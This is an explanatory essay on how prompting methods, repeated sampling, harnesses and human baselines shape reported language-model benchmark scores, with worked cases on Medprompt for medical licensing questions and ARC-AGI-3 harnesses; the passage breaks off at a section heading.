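Putting a few solved examples before the question can improve a prompt. The model tends to continue the pattern in the examples, but the results can be erratic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which just reordering the examples moved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a sentiment test from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, near the best result at the time.

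A tester can also give the model a role or a format. A model may answer a yes-or-no question with "it depends" and get no credit, even if its explanation contains the right answer. Telling the model to commit to one answer fixes this without teaching it anything about the subject. Programs can also search for good instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), an automatic search matched or beat the standard human-written instructions on 17 of 21 tasks.

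### Chain of thought

A chain of thought records intermediate results. It also lets the model compute more, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes.

Wei and colleagues prompted models with eight example problems and their worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT model and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports one such rise, from 16% to 47%. Accuracy rose very little or fell on single-step problems and for small models, which wrote fluent but illogical working.

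To find out why the method helped, Wei and colleagues tried prompts that kept only part of it. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no written steps. In another, it gave its answer before its reasoning. Both did about as well as an ordinary prompt. So the extra computation helped only when the model used it to write out steps before the answer.

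The logic of the worked examples matters little. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) rewrote the examples for BIG-Bench Hard so that they reached correct answers through invalid reasoning, such as "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018". With these examples Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored almost as well as with valid ones, and better than when it gave only answers. At least three of the original sets of examples already contained unnoticed mistakes. This is good evidence that the prompt elicited a skill Codex already had, because Codex can't have learned valid reasoning from invalid examples. But the evidence comes from one model and doesn't show which features of the examples raise scores.

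### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models solve each problem 40 times with some randomness and took the most common final answer (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). This raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single chain of thought to 74.4%.

Voting works because different mistakes usually lead to different answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A vote among 40 samples will almost always pick the right answer. But if the model is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong, and taking more samples will make that more likely. This is why a weak model gains little. Voting raised the score of UL2, a much smaller model than PaLM, from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems.

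Voting works without an answer key, but only when answers can match, as numbers or multiple-choice letters can, so it suits exams better than essays. Medprompt, the method in the medical licensing case below, combines voting with worked examples and chain of thought.

### Checkers and pass@k

If something can check the answers, only one of a model's attempts needs to be correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Codex on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when the researchers kept the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they used the test's own marking programs to choose.

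The last figure is pass@100. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k,

and the score for a test is the average of this over all its problems. The tester doesn't know *p*, so Chen and colleagues draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

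where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain only wrong answers.

Suppose one of five samples is correct and *k* is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/5 into the first formula gives 36%, but this shortcut is too low on average. If the true success rate is 20%, the true pass@2 is 36%. Over many repetitions of the five-sample experiment, the estimator averages 36% and the shortcut averages 32.8%.

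As the comparison of attempts between people and AI showed, pass@k isn't comparable to the score of people who submitted one answer each. It is also a poor measure of skill when *k* is large, because any chance of success above zero eventually pushes it toward 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A small model reached 100% on the set with 8,192 attempts per problem, but random guesses among those 30 answers would reach 97% with 100 attempts per problem.

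Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given proportion of attempts. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never the rest both score 50% with one attempt. Over ten attempts, the share of problems solved at least once (pass@10) is 99.9% for the first model and still 50% for the second. If a problem counts only when the model solves it in at least 80% of attempts, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%.

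Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much of pass@k remains when the system has to choose one answer itself. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama 3 model on competition-style maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best result from voting, or from a second model that scored the answers, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. For more than half the problems, the samples included a correct answer that the system failed to select. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines this difference as the generation-verification gap.

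Pass@k is still useful as an upper limit on what choosing among samples can achieve. Brown and colleagues found that no Pythia model solved any problem from a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts, so a better way of choosing among the samples could not have helped.

Repeated sampling can produce large, real gains when a checker can confirm a correct answer without being given it in advance, as a proof checker can for formal mathematical proofs. The headline result from Brown and colleagues is harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. But the same tests selected the winning attempt and scored it. A programmer who has only a bug report may not have such tests, so the 56% describes the model together with an unusually good checker.

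*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more sampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers are right. On harder problems, where the model is right 1% of the time, only 17% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but doesn't change these proportions. Language models used as judges can be much less reliable than this checker. According to *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), the judge in one measure of mathematical reasoning approved most of the wrong answers it was given.

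### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. In October 2022, Suzgun and colleagues at Google and Stanford picked 23 tasks on which no earlier model result had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, each task also had to have a human score, at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, and answers that a program could mark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the raters as "relevant human experts", so the average rater may be well above the average member of the public.

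Suzgun and colleagues then gave three models worked examples with a chain of thought. PaLM passed the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*. All three scored at least ten percentage points higher than they did with prompts that asked only for answers.

The rise from no tasks to 17 is not due to prompting alone. The count starts at zero because the tasks were chosen as ones where models in earlier published results had not beaten the human rater, and Codex was a different model from those Schaeffer and colleagues list as having failed. Choosing tasks this way also makes it likelier that some crossings are due to luck. With about 250 questions per task, a score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a model that had scored just below the rater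 could pass on a second try without any real improvement. Luck might explain a few crossings, but a gain of ten points or more is too large for luck to explain most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues made the cleaner comparison by running Codex on the tasks with and without chain of thought, using the same settings. Their results closely matched the published scores on every task except word sorting. Codex scored higher on average with chain of thought, and most of the gain came from algorithmic tasks, such as working out whether a logical expression is true. On tasks that depended more on understanding language, it improved only modestly or got worse. This fits the explanation that writing out steps helps when a problem divides into steps. Even with chain of thought, Codex did not outscore the average rater on six of the 23 tasks.

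In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a later OpenAI model write its reasoning as a program. A Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the model filled in the results of the others, such as a line that called for detecting sarcasm. This system scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, 12 points more than chain of thought. It beat the average human raters overall, but it beat the best raters only on the algorithmic tasks. Some of its success on those tasks came from the interpreter, since long sums are much easier in Python than in words. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a harder successor to the benchmark because leading models were already scoring near the maximum on the original.

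### GPT-4 on theory-of-mind questions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one test question, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and leaves them under the bed. Does Sarah assume that the shoes are still under the dress?

Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, asked GPT-4 each of 16 theory-of-mind questions 20 times. With a plain prompt, it got nearly 80% right, below the human average of 87%. Telling it to think step by step added 10 percentage points. When the prompt also included two worked examples, GPT-4 got every question right every time.

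The entire rise came from four questions, on which GPT-4 had averaged 16%. Worked examples about photographs or everyday mishaps, which didn't involve anyone's beliefs, also improved its answers to these four, so the prompt probably didn't teach GPT-4 how to reason about beliefs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, went from about 50% to 91%, partly because it stopped replying that the story didn't give enough information.

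The study is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 outperformed people. Repeating a question shows how consistent the model is, but there were only 16 questions, and a system with a true accuracy of 87% would get all 16 right about 11% of the time. The conditions also differed. The 125 human participants had 18 seconds to read each story and then answered from memory by clicking yes or no. GPT-4 had the story in its prompt and could explain its answers, and the researchers accepted some replies that called the answer unclear if they included the correct reasoning. Moghaddam and Honey write that a direct numerical comparison is "not warranted".

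Other tests of the same ability gave lower scores. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks of two classic kinds, about as well as six-year-old children.

### GPT-4.5 in a Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators who can't tell the difference will choose the AI half the time, so the baseline is 50%.

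All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Some also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who is interested in video games and internet culture, writes very short replies, uses a little slang and doesn't pretend to know much. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
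|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |

Jones and Bergen used the same version of GPT-4.5 throughout, so the persona explains its rise from 36% to 73%. This is much stronger evidence of passing the human baseline than the theory-of-mind result, because it comes from 254 games with the persona and held in two separate groups of people.

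Whether the other rows count as passes depends on the standard. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do not choose it as the human significantly less than half the time, which is easier to achieve with a small sample. GPT-4.5 without the persona passed among the online workers with 42%, because over 76 games that was not significantly below 50%. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona met the stricter standard of being chosen significantly more than half the time in both groups.

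The result is better evidence that GPT-4.5 can seem human than that it is intelligent. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they most often gave the style of the messages as the reason for their verdicts. One could object that the people who wrote the persona deserve the credit, but Jones and Bergen reply that developers could fine-tune a model to behave the same way without the prompt. That is a good answer when judging what GPT-4.5 can do, but the 36% is the right figure for how human it seems with only basic instructions.

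### Tuned prompts, lucky prompts and leaked questions

A tester who keeps rewriting a prompt after looking at the model's mistakes may end up with one that suits those questions but scores lower on new questions of the same kind. Testers can avoid this by developing the prompt on some questions and reporting the score on others. Wei and colleagues did this with PaLM on a test of whether statements about sport are plausible. They used the first ten questions as worked examples and scored the model on the rest. It got 95.4% right, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

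A gain that disappears when someone rewords the prompt is another sign that the prompt was tuned. Wei and colleagues had three people independently write the working for the maths examples in their prompt. The scores varied, but every version beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

Luck can also inflate a score, even if nobody adjusts a prompt to the questions. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 250 questions, and the model's true accuracy with each is 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would on average be about 5 points too high. The effect is usually smaller in practice because the prompts are tested on the same questions, but it could still put a model above a slightly higher human baseline. On a fresh set of questions, the winning prompt's score would fall back towards the others. Readers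 can't judge the size of this effect if a report gives only the best score and not the number of prompts tried.

The two Turing-test studies selected their prompts differently. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen reported that their best GPT-4 prompt succeeded in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. Picking the best prompt could only raise GPT-4's score, so the conclusion that it fell short was safe, but a win by a few points could have come from the selection alone. For the 2025 study, they chose the persona in a preliminary experiment with five prompts and seven models, then tested it in new games with preregistered hypotheses.

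Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. A model that recalls answers from its training data will do worse on new questions, or on old ones with the details changed. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 programming problems by hand because Codex's training code contained solutions to many published problems.

A model's written working can help show whether it had memorised the answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers that LaMDA, a Google model, gave to maths problems, and found sound reasoning in all but two. A model that had memorised only the final answers would probably have produced more faulty working, though one that had seen full solutions might not have.

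The theory-of-mind stories came from a study published in 2011, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. Moghaddam and Honey argue that this hardly affects their findings, because they wrote the prompts themselves and asked the same questions before and after changing the prompts. This is a reasonable defence of the rise from 80% to 100%, but a weaker defence of the comparison with people. Having seen the stories could have raised both of GPT-4's scores without affecting the human scores.

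## Worked case: GPT-4 on medical licensing questions

In November 2023, researchers at Microsoft used a prompting method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score on US medical licensing questions from 81.4% to 90.2%. This moved GPT-4 from below to above a widely quoted human expert score of 87%, but that score is a weak baseline because it appears to come from a different set of questions.

### The MedQA questions

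*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, MedQA. Its US part has 12,723 questions from real and practice exams that anyone could find online. Many describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, set aside 10,178 questions for training and 1,273 for testing, and deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. The best system they tried got 36.7% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

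### How Medprompt works

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, designed Medprompt to prepare a library of worked examples before the test:

1. A small separate model turns each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each training question and gives an answer.
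3. If the answer matches the key, the program stores the question with its embedding and reasoning. Otherwise it discards the question.

It then handles each test question as follows:

1. The program computes the question's embedding and finds the five stored questions closest to it.
2. It puts these five into the prompt, with their reasoning and answers, ahead of the test question.
3. It shuffles the answer options and asks GPT-4 to reason and answer. It does this five times, shuffling the options each time.
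4. The most common answer wins.

The check against the answer key misses some bad reasoning, since a random guess among four options would be correct a quarter of the time. This may do little harm, because Codex did almost as well on BIG-Bench Hard with invalid worked examples as with valid ones.

The answer options are shuffled because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) found that InstructGPT chose option D for 414 of the 1,273 test questions, although D was right for only 265. GPT-4 has a milder bias. If it is unsure and leans towards the last option, shuffling spreads those votes over different answers, while a well-supported answer can win in any order.

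### What each step added

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives GPT-4's MedQA score after each addition:

| Prompt | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples added | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Reasoning added to the examples | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Similar examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | 1.8 |

In the paper's text, Nori and colleagues credit the vote with 2.2 points, slightly more than these scores imply. Each technique's measured gain also depends on the order in which the techniques were added. Nori and colleagues chose that order, and they note that a sounder method would average each technique's contribution over every possible order, which takes far more runs. With 20 examples and 11 votes, the score rose a little further, to 90.6%.

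GPT-4 did better with examples of its own reasoning than with examples written by clinicians. With five fixed examples and no vote, it scored 86.9% with its own reasoning and 83.8% with the clinicians', perhaps because its explanations were longer and went in smaller steps. Earlier that year, in March 2023, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported no benefit from a simpler kind of chain of thought, in which GPT-4 was told to think step by step on a practice exam.

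The advertised gain of nine points is the difference between Medprompt's 90.2% and the 81.4% that GPT-4 scored in March with five random examples in the prompt. In November, GPT-4 scored 83.9% with the same kind of prompt. Medprompt added 6.3 points to that November score. The other 2.5 points may come from an update to GPT-4 or from details of the set-up.

There is good evidence that most of the skill was already in the model. In March, Nori and colleagues also tested GPT-4's base model, which scored 86.1% with five plain examples. The training that made GPT-4 safer and better at following instructions seems to have lowered its score on this test by nearly five points, and Medprompt may have recovered some of those points.

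Medprompt may have supplied knowledge, because it drew on a library of answered exam questions. Nori and colleagues stress that it needs no expert-written content, but somebody with medical knowledge wrote the answer key. A stored question that closely resembled a test question could even reveal the answer. If this happened often, choosing similar examples instead of random ones should have helped a great deal, but it raised GPT-4's score by only 1.1 points, from 87.3%.

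### The held-out questions

Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each of nine medical test sets until they had finished designing Medprompt, to avoid tuning the prompt to the test. With Medprompt, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest, and it scored higher on the held-out questions in six of the nine sets.

The held-out parts are small, with about 255 questions from MedQA and 20 from a genetics set, so the 0.7-point difference means little. But the held-out scores show no sign of such tuning. Medprompt also raised scores on eight sets of exam questions in nursing, law, accounting and other fields. The average gain over asking the question alone was 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical sets.

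The held-out questions can't rule out leakage. They were as public as the rest, so GPT-4 could have met either kind in training.

### The pass mark

GPT-4 could pass the licensing exam without Medprompt. Passing requires getting about 60% of the multiple-choice questions right. In March, Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 an official practice exam, and it scored 84.3% with no examples in the prompt and 86.7% with five. Its 81.4% on MedQA was more than 20 points above the pass mark.

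Prompting did matter for Codex, an older model. Liévin and colleagues found that it scored 56.6% on MedQA when given five examples and asked to answer directly, and 60.2% when it reasoned first and they took a vote over 100 samples. The higher score matches the pass mark, which is approximate. Google's Flan-PaLM passed more clearly in December 2022, with 67.6%.

### The physician score

Liévin and colleagues give 87% as the "human (expert) score" for both MedQA and the licensing questions in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, explains that 87% is roughly the 95th percentile among people who take the real US exam. Most of them are medical students and trainees, so the "expert" is an excellent exam candidate who may have little experience of practising medicine.

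The 87% figure seems to have been taken from MMLU's licensing questions and applied to MedQA without anyone giving physicians the MedQA test. Codex scored about 13 points lower on MedQA than on MMLU's licensing questions, and if people also find MedQA harder, 87% is too high for it. But the four-option version of MedQA leaves out a wrong option, which makes the questions easier. With five examples, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on that version and 78.6% on the five-option one. The right figure for top candidates could therefore be above or below 87%.

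At face value, GPT-4 passed the human figure of 87% once the examples included reasoning, but its lead of 0.3 points is well within the standard error of about 0.9. The full Medprompt score is 3.2 points above the human figure, nearly four standard errors, so the sample of questions is large enough to support that lead. The remaining doubt is about the human figure.

Later work has often repeated the 87% without these qualifications. *AgentClinic* (2024) cites it when describing the 90.2% as "above human performance", and Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) use it as the human expert baseline in *From Small to Large*. *MedXpertQA* (2025), a harder benchmark, has a sounder baseline, based on the answers that exam candidates gave to the original versions of its questions, often at least 500 answers per question. The candidates averaged about 44%. The baseline's label, "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", is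 generous, since it refers to senior students and trainees.

### General and specialist models

Medprompt took GPT-4 past the best specialist model of the time, Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had scored 86.5%. GPT-4 with Medprompt got about 125 of the 1,273 questions wrong, 27% fewer than the roughly 172 that Med-PaLM 2 missed.

Med-PaLM 2 combined specialist training with elaborate prompting, so comparing it with GPT-4 does not show that prompting a general model beats specialist training. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) describe its prompting method, called ensemble refinement, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. The model first writes 11 answers with reasoning. It then reads all 11 and writes an improved answer, repeating this step 33 times for a total of 44 calls to the model per question. The most common improved answer is the final one.

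| Model | Five examples | Elaborate prompting | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, standard version | 79.7% | 85.4% | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 81.4% | 90.2% | 5 |

The 86.5% score came from a version that Google had fine-tuned only on MedQA. GPT-4 was ahead with both simple and elaborate prompts, so extra calls don't explain its lead. Building the example library took at least 10,178 calls, but that is only about eight per test question.

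The comparison can't isolate the effect of specialist training because the two systems started from different models. Google fine-tuned PaLM 2, which may have been a weaker model than GPT-4 to begin with. A fair test would compare fine-tuning with Medprompt on the same general model. Both teams used the same 10,178 MedQA training questions, but Google used them to change its model's parameters, while Microsoft used them as a source of examples. The result shows that a model could lead on these tests without medical fine-tuning, but not that such training is useless, and Nori and colleagues call fine-tuning an important subject for research.

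Possible leakage of test questions into the training data makes the comparison even less certain. Google could search PaLM 2's training data, where Singhal and colleagues found long overlaps with only 12 of the 1,273 test questions. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so in March Nori and colleagues at Microsoft had to look for memorisation by prompting the model to reproduce test items. It reproduced some questions from a well-known reading test but none from the official licensing materials. A match is good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one proves little. It is more reassuring that GPT-4 did as well on the official materials, which were behind a paywall, as on the public questions.

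### The MMLU record of December 2023

A month after Medprompt, Google and Microsoft each reported passing the human expert level on the full MMLU, and each needed an elaborate procedure to do it.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its new models, gives Gemini Ultra 90.04% and calls it the first model above the expert level of 89.8%. For each question, the system drew 32 answers with reasoning. If enough of them agreed, it used the most common answer; otherwise, it used the model's single most likely answer without reasoning. With five plain examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below both the expert level and GPT-4's 86.4%.

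On 12 December, Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) responded with a higher score for GPT-4. The original Medprompt reached 89.1%, and increasing the number of votes from five to 20 raised this to 89.56%, still just short of the expert level. Microsoft then added a simpler prompt and combined its answers with Medprompt's, partly based on GPT-4's confidence scores for each. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%. The work took a couple of days. Outsiders could not yet repeat it because OpenAI's public service did not provide the confidence scores.

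Both results are best read as ties. Even on a test of 10,000 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, as large as Medprompt+'s lead over the expert level. The expert level is much less certain than the model's score. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* estimated it from the 95th percentile of real test-takers where such data existed and from "an educated guess" elsewhere. It represents top performance in every subject at once, which no single person would come close to. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%.

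### Medical tests in 2025 and 2026

Several systems have scored higher on MedQA since Medprompt. According to Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, Google's specialist Med-Gemini reached 91.1%, and OpenAI's general model o1-preview then reached 96.0%. *Second Opinion Matters* (2025), which promotes combining several models, reports 96.8% for the medical ensemble Sully MedCon-1 and 94.0% for OpenAI's o3.

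However, scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Second Opinion Matters* reports a MedQA score of 72.2% for the general model Llama 4 Maverick, while Nananukul and Kejriwal report 89.9%. That gap of nearly 18 points is twice the gain from Medprompt.

Comparing models within one study is safer. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models with identical prompts in September 2026. Two general models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied for first on MedQA with 94.7%. The best specialist, Google's MedGemma 27B, scored 92.0%, about the same as Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model with a third of its parameters. But the smallest specialist, MedGemma 4B, scored 85.6% and beat two general models twice its size. Medical training may therefore still help where a hospital needs a small model that runs on its own computers. The MedGemma models date from May 2025, which puts them at a disadvantage against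 general models released in 2026.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The two leading models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they couldn't. Memorisation probably explains a minority of the score, although a model may have seen a question without being able to reproduce it.

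### Exam scores and clinical work

Doctors have to diagnose patients without a list of four possible answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three sets of questions, the average score of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points, which suggests that they relied more on the options than general models did. The scores without options can't show whether AI is better than doctors, because people would lose points too and nobody tested them on this version.

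Exam questions can also be answerable without information that a doctor would need. Nori and colleagues found 314 questions in official self-assessment papers that referred to an image or other media. GPT-4 could see only the text, but when given five examples it got 70% of these questions right, partly by working out which option fitted the rest of the description. The real exam also has 13 simulated cases in which the candidate must manage a patient over time, which Nori and colleagues did not test. In Microsoft's later diagnostic study, where the test-taker had to ask for each finding, GPT-4o solved only 49% of cases, whereas *Second Opinion Matters* reports a score of 85% for it on MedQA. The diagnostic cases were unusually hard, so the format explains only some of the difference.

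Answering patients' questions in writing is a little closer to clinical work than answering licensing questions. Singhal and colleagues had physicians compare Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 patient questions with other physicians' answers. The raters favoured the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus. On the ninth, they found more inaccurate or irrelevant material in the model's answers.

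A model's exam score is also a poor guide to what happens when doctors use it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, about half of those they had given, but it also led them to abandon 23 right ones.

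## Raising scores with a harness, and checking who supplied the skill

In July 2026, OpenAI nearly tripled its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by turning on two settings, neither of which gave the model any information about the games. Some other harnesses contain a lot of advice, and a few can answer most of a test's questions without using the model. A high score may therefore reflect the harness author's skill more than the model's.

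### What a harness does

Much of a harness's work is memory, since a model playing a game knows only what the harness sends it before each move.

A model's memory is limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An ARC-AGI-3 board has 64 × 64 cells, so it takes at least 4,096 characters at one character per cell. A window of 175,000 characters holds at most 42 such boards, but a single hard level can take several hundred moves. When the window is full, a harness can drop the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that saves every move and result to a file, which the model searches with its own code. This works even for files of more than 100,000 lines.

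A harness can also change what the model sees. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists several ways to present the same board, including an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects and a list of what the last move changed. Other harnesses add tools, such as a Python interpreter, or run a loop in which the model proposes an answer, gets back a list of any errors and tries again.

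Some harnesses call a model several times in different roles, as MAI-DxO did with its five simulated doctors. In Arcgentica, a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a coordinator gives jobs to other model calls instead of playing the game itself. They return short summaries, which keep the coordinator's context window from filling up.

Adding features to a harness doesn't always help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists an adaptation of the OpenClaw harness that has memory and can run code but scored only 5.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Another harness, which let a coding agent search its game logs with Python, scored 50.2%, although a difference between the models may explain part of that gap.

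### Two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI wanted to know why it played simple puzzle games so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, Sol also began to lose its earliest moves.

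OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Press coverage made the gain look bigger. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set the 38.3% beside a score of 7.8%, which would be a fivefold rise, but the 38.3% comes from the public games and the 7.8% from the semi-private ones. The headline's comparison with Claude Opus 5 also mixes sets, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the official leaderboard, which doesn't use the public games. Correcting for the difference between the sets is hard because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about it. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games "materially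 easier", while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

Other harnesses took Sol much further on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and in a harness of their own called Schema. In Schema, the model writes a program that predicts the result of each move, and the work goes in four steps:

1. The model writes down its current idea of the rules as code.
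2. The harness replays all past moves through the program and reports every wrong prediction, so that the model can correct the rules.
3. The model searches for a route to the goal inside the program, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The harness plays the route and stops at the first move whose result differs from the prediction.

The table combines the results of OpenAI and Zeng and colleagues for Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

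| Harness | What the model gets | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | Lasting notes and code execution | 62.3% |
| Schema | Checks and searches for its own model of the game | 96.7% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. Sol scored higher than that only when it could run code, which the testers could not do. Schema scored 99.2% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and finished every game in fewer actions than the official human baseline.

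### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, it used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. Astra scored as follows on the semi-private games:

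| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be luck. More reasoning effort generally helped on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that Astra spent much of its effort on the Standard harness working out the same things again, as Sol had done. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the Standard runs.

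Whether the harness took Astra past human performance depends on the human baseline used. The official baseline is the median finisher's action count. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat it on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Astra's best Standard score, 62.7%, is well short of the official baseline, so Astra passed it only with the harness.

Astra probably didn't need the better harness to beat the average tester. Its three highest scores on the Standard harness are above the average tester's 48%, though its score at medium effort is below. The comparison is uncertain because the 48% is for the public games. If the semi-private games are easier, as ARC Prize now believes, the average tester would also score higher on them.

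### Minimal and production harnesses

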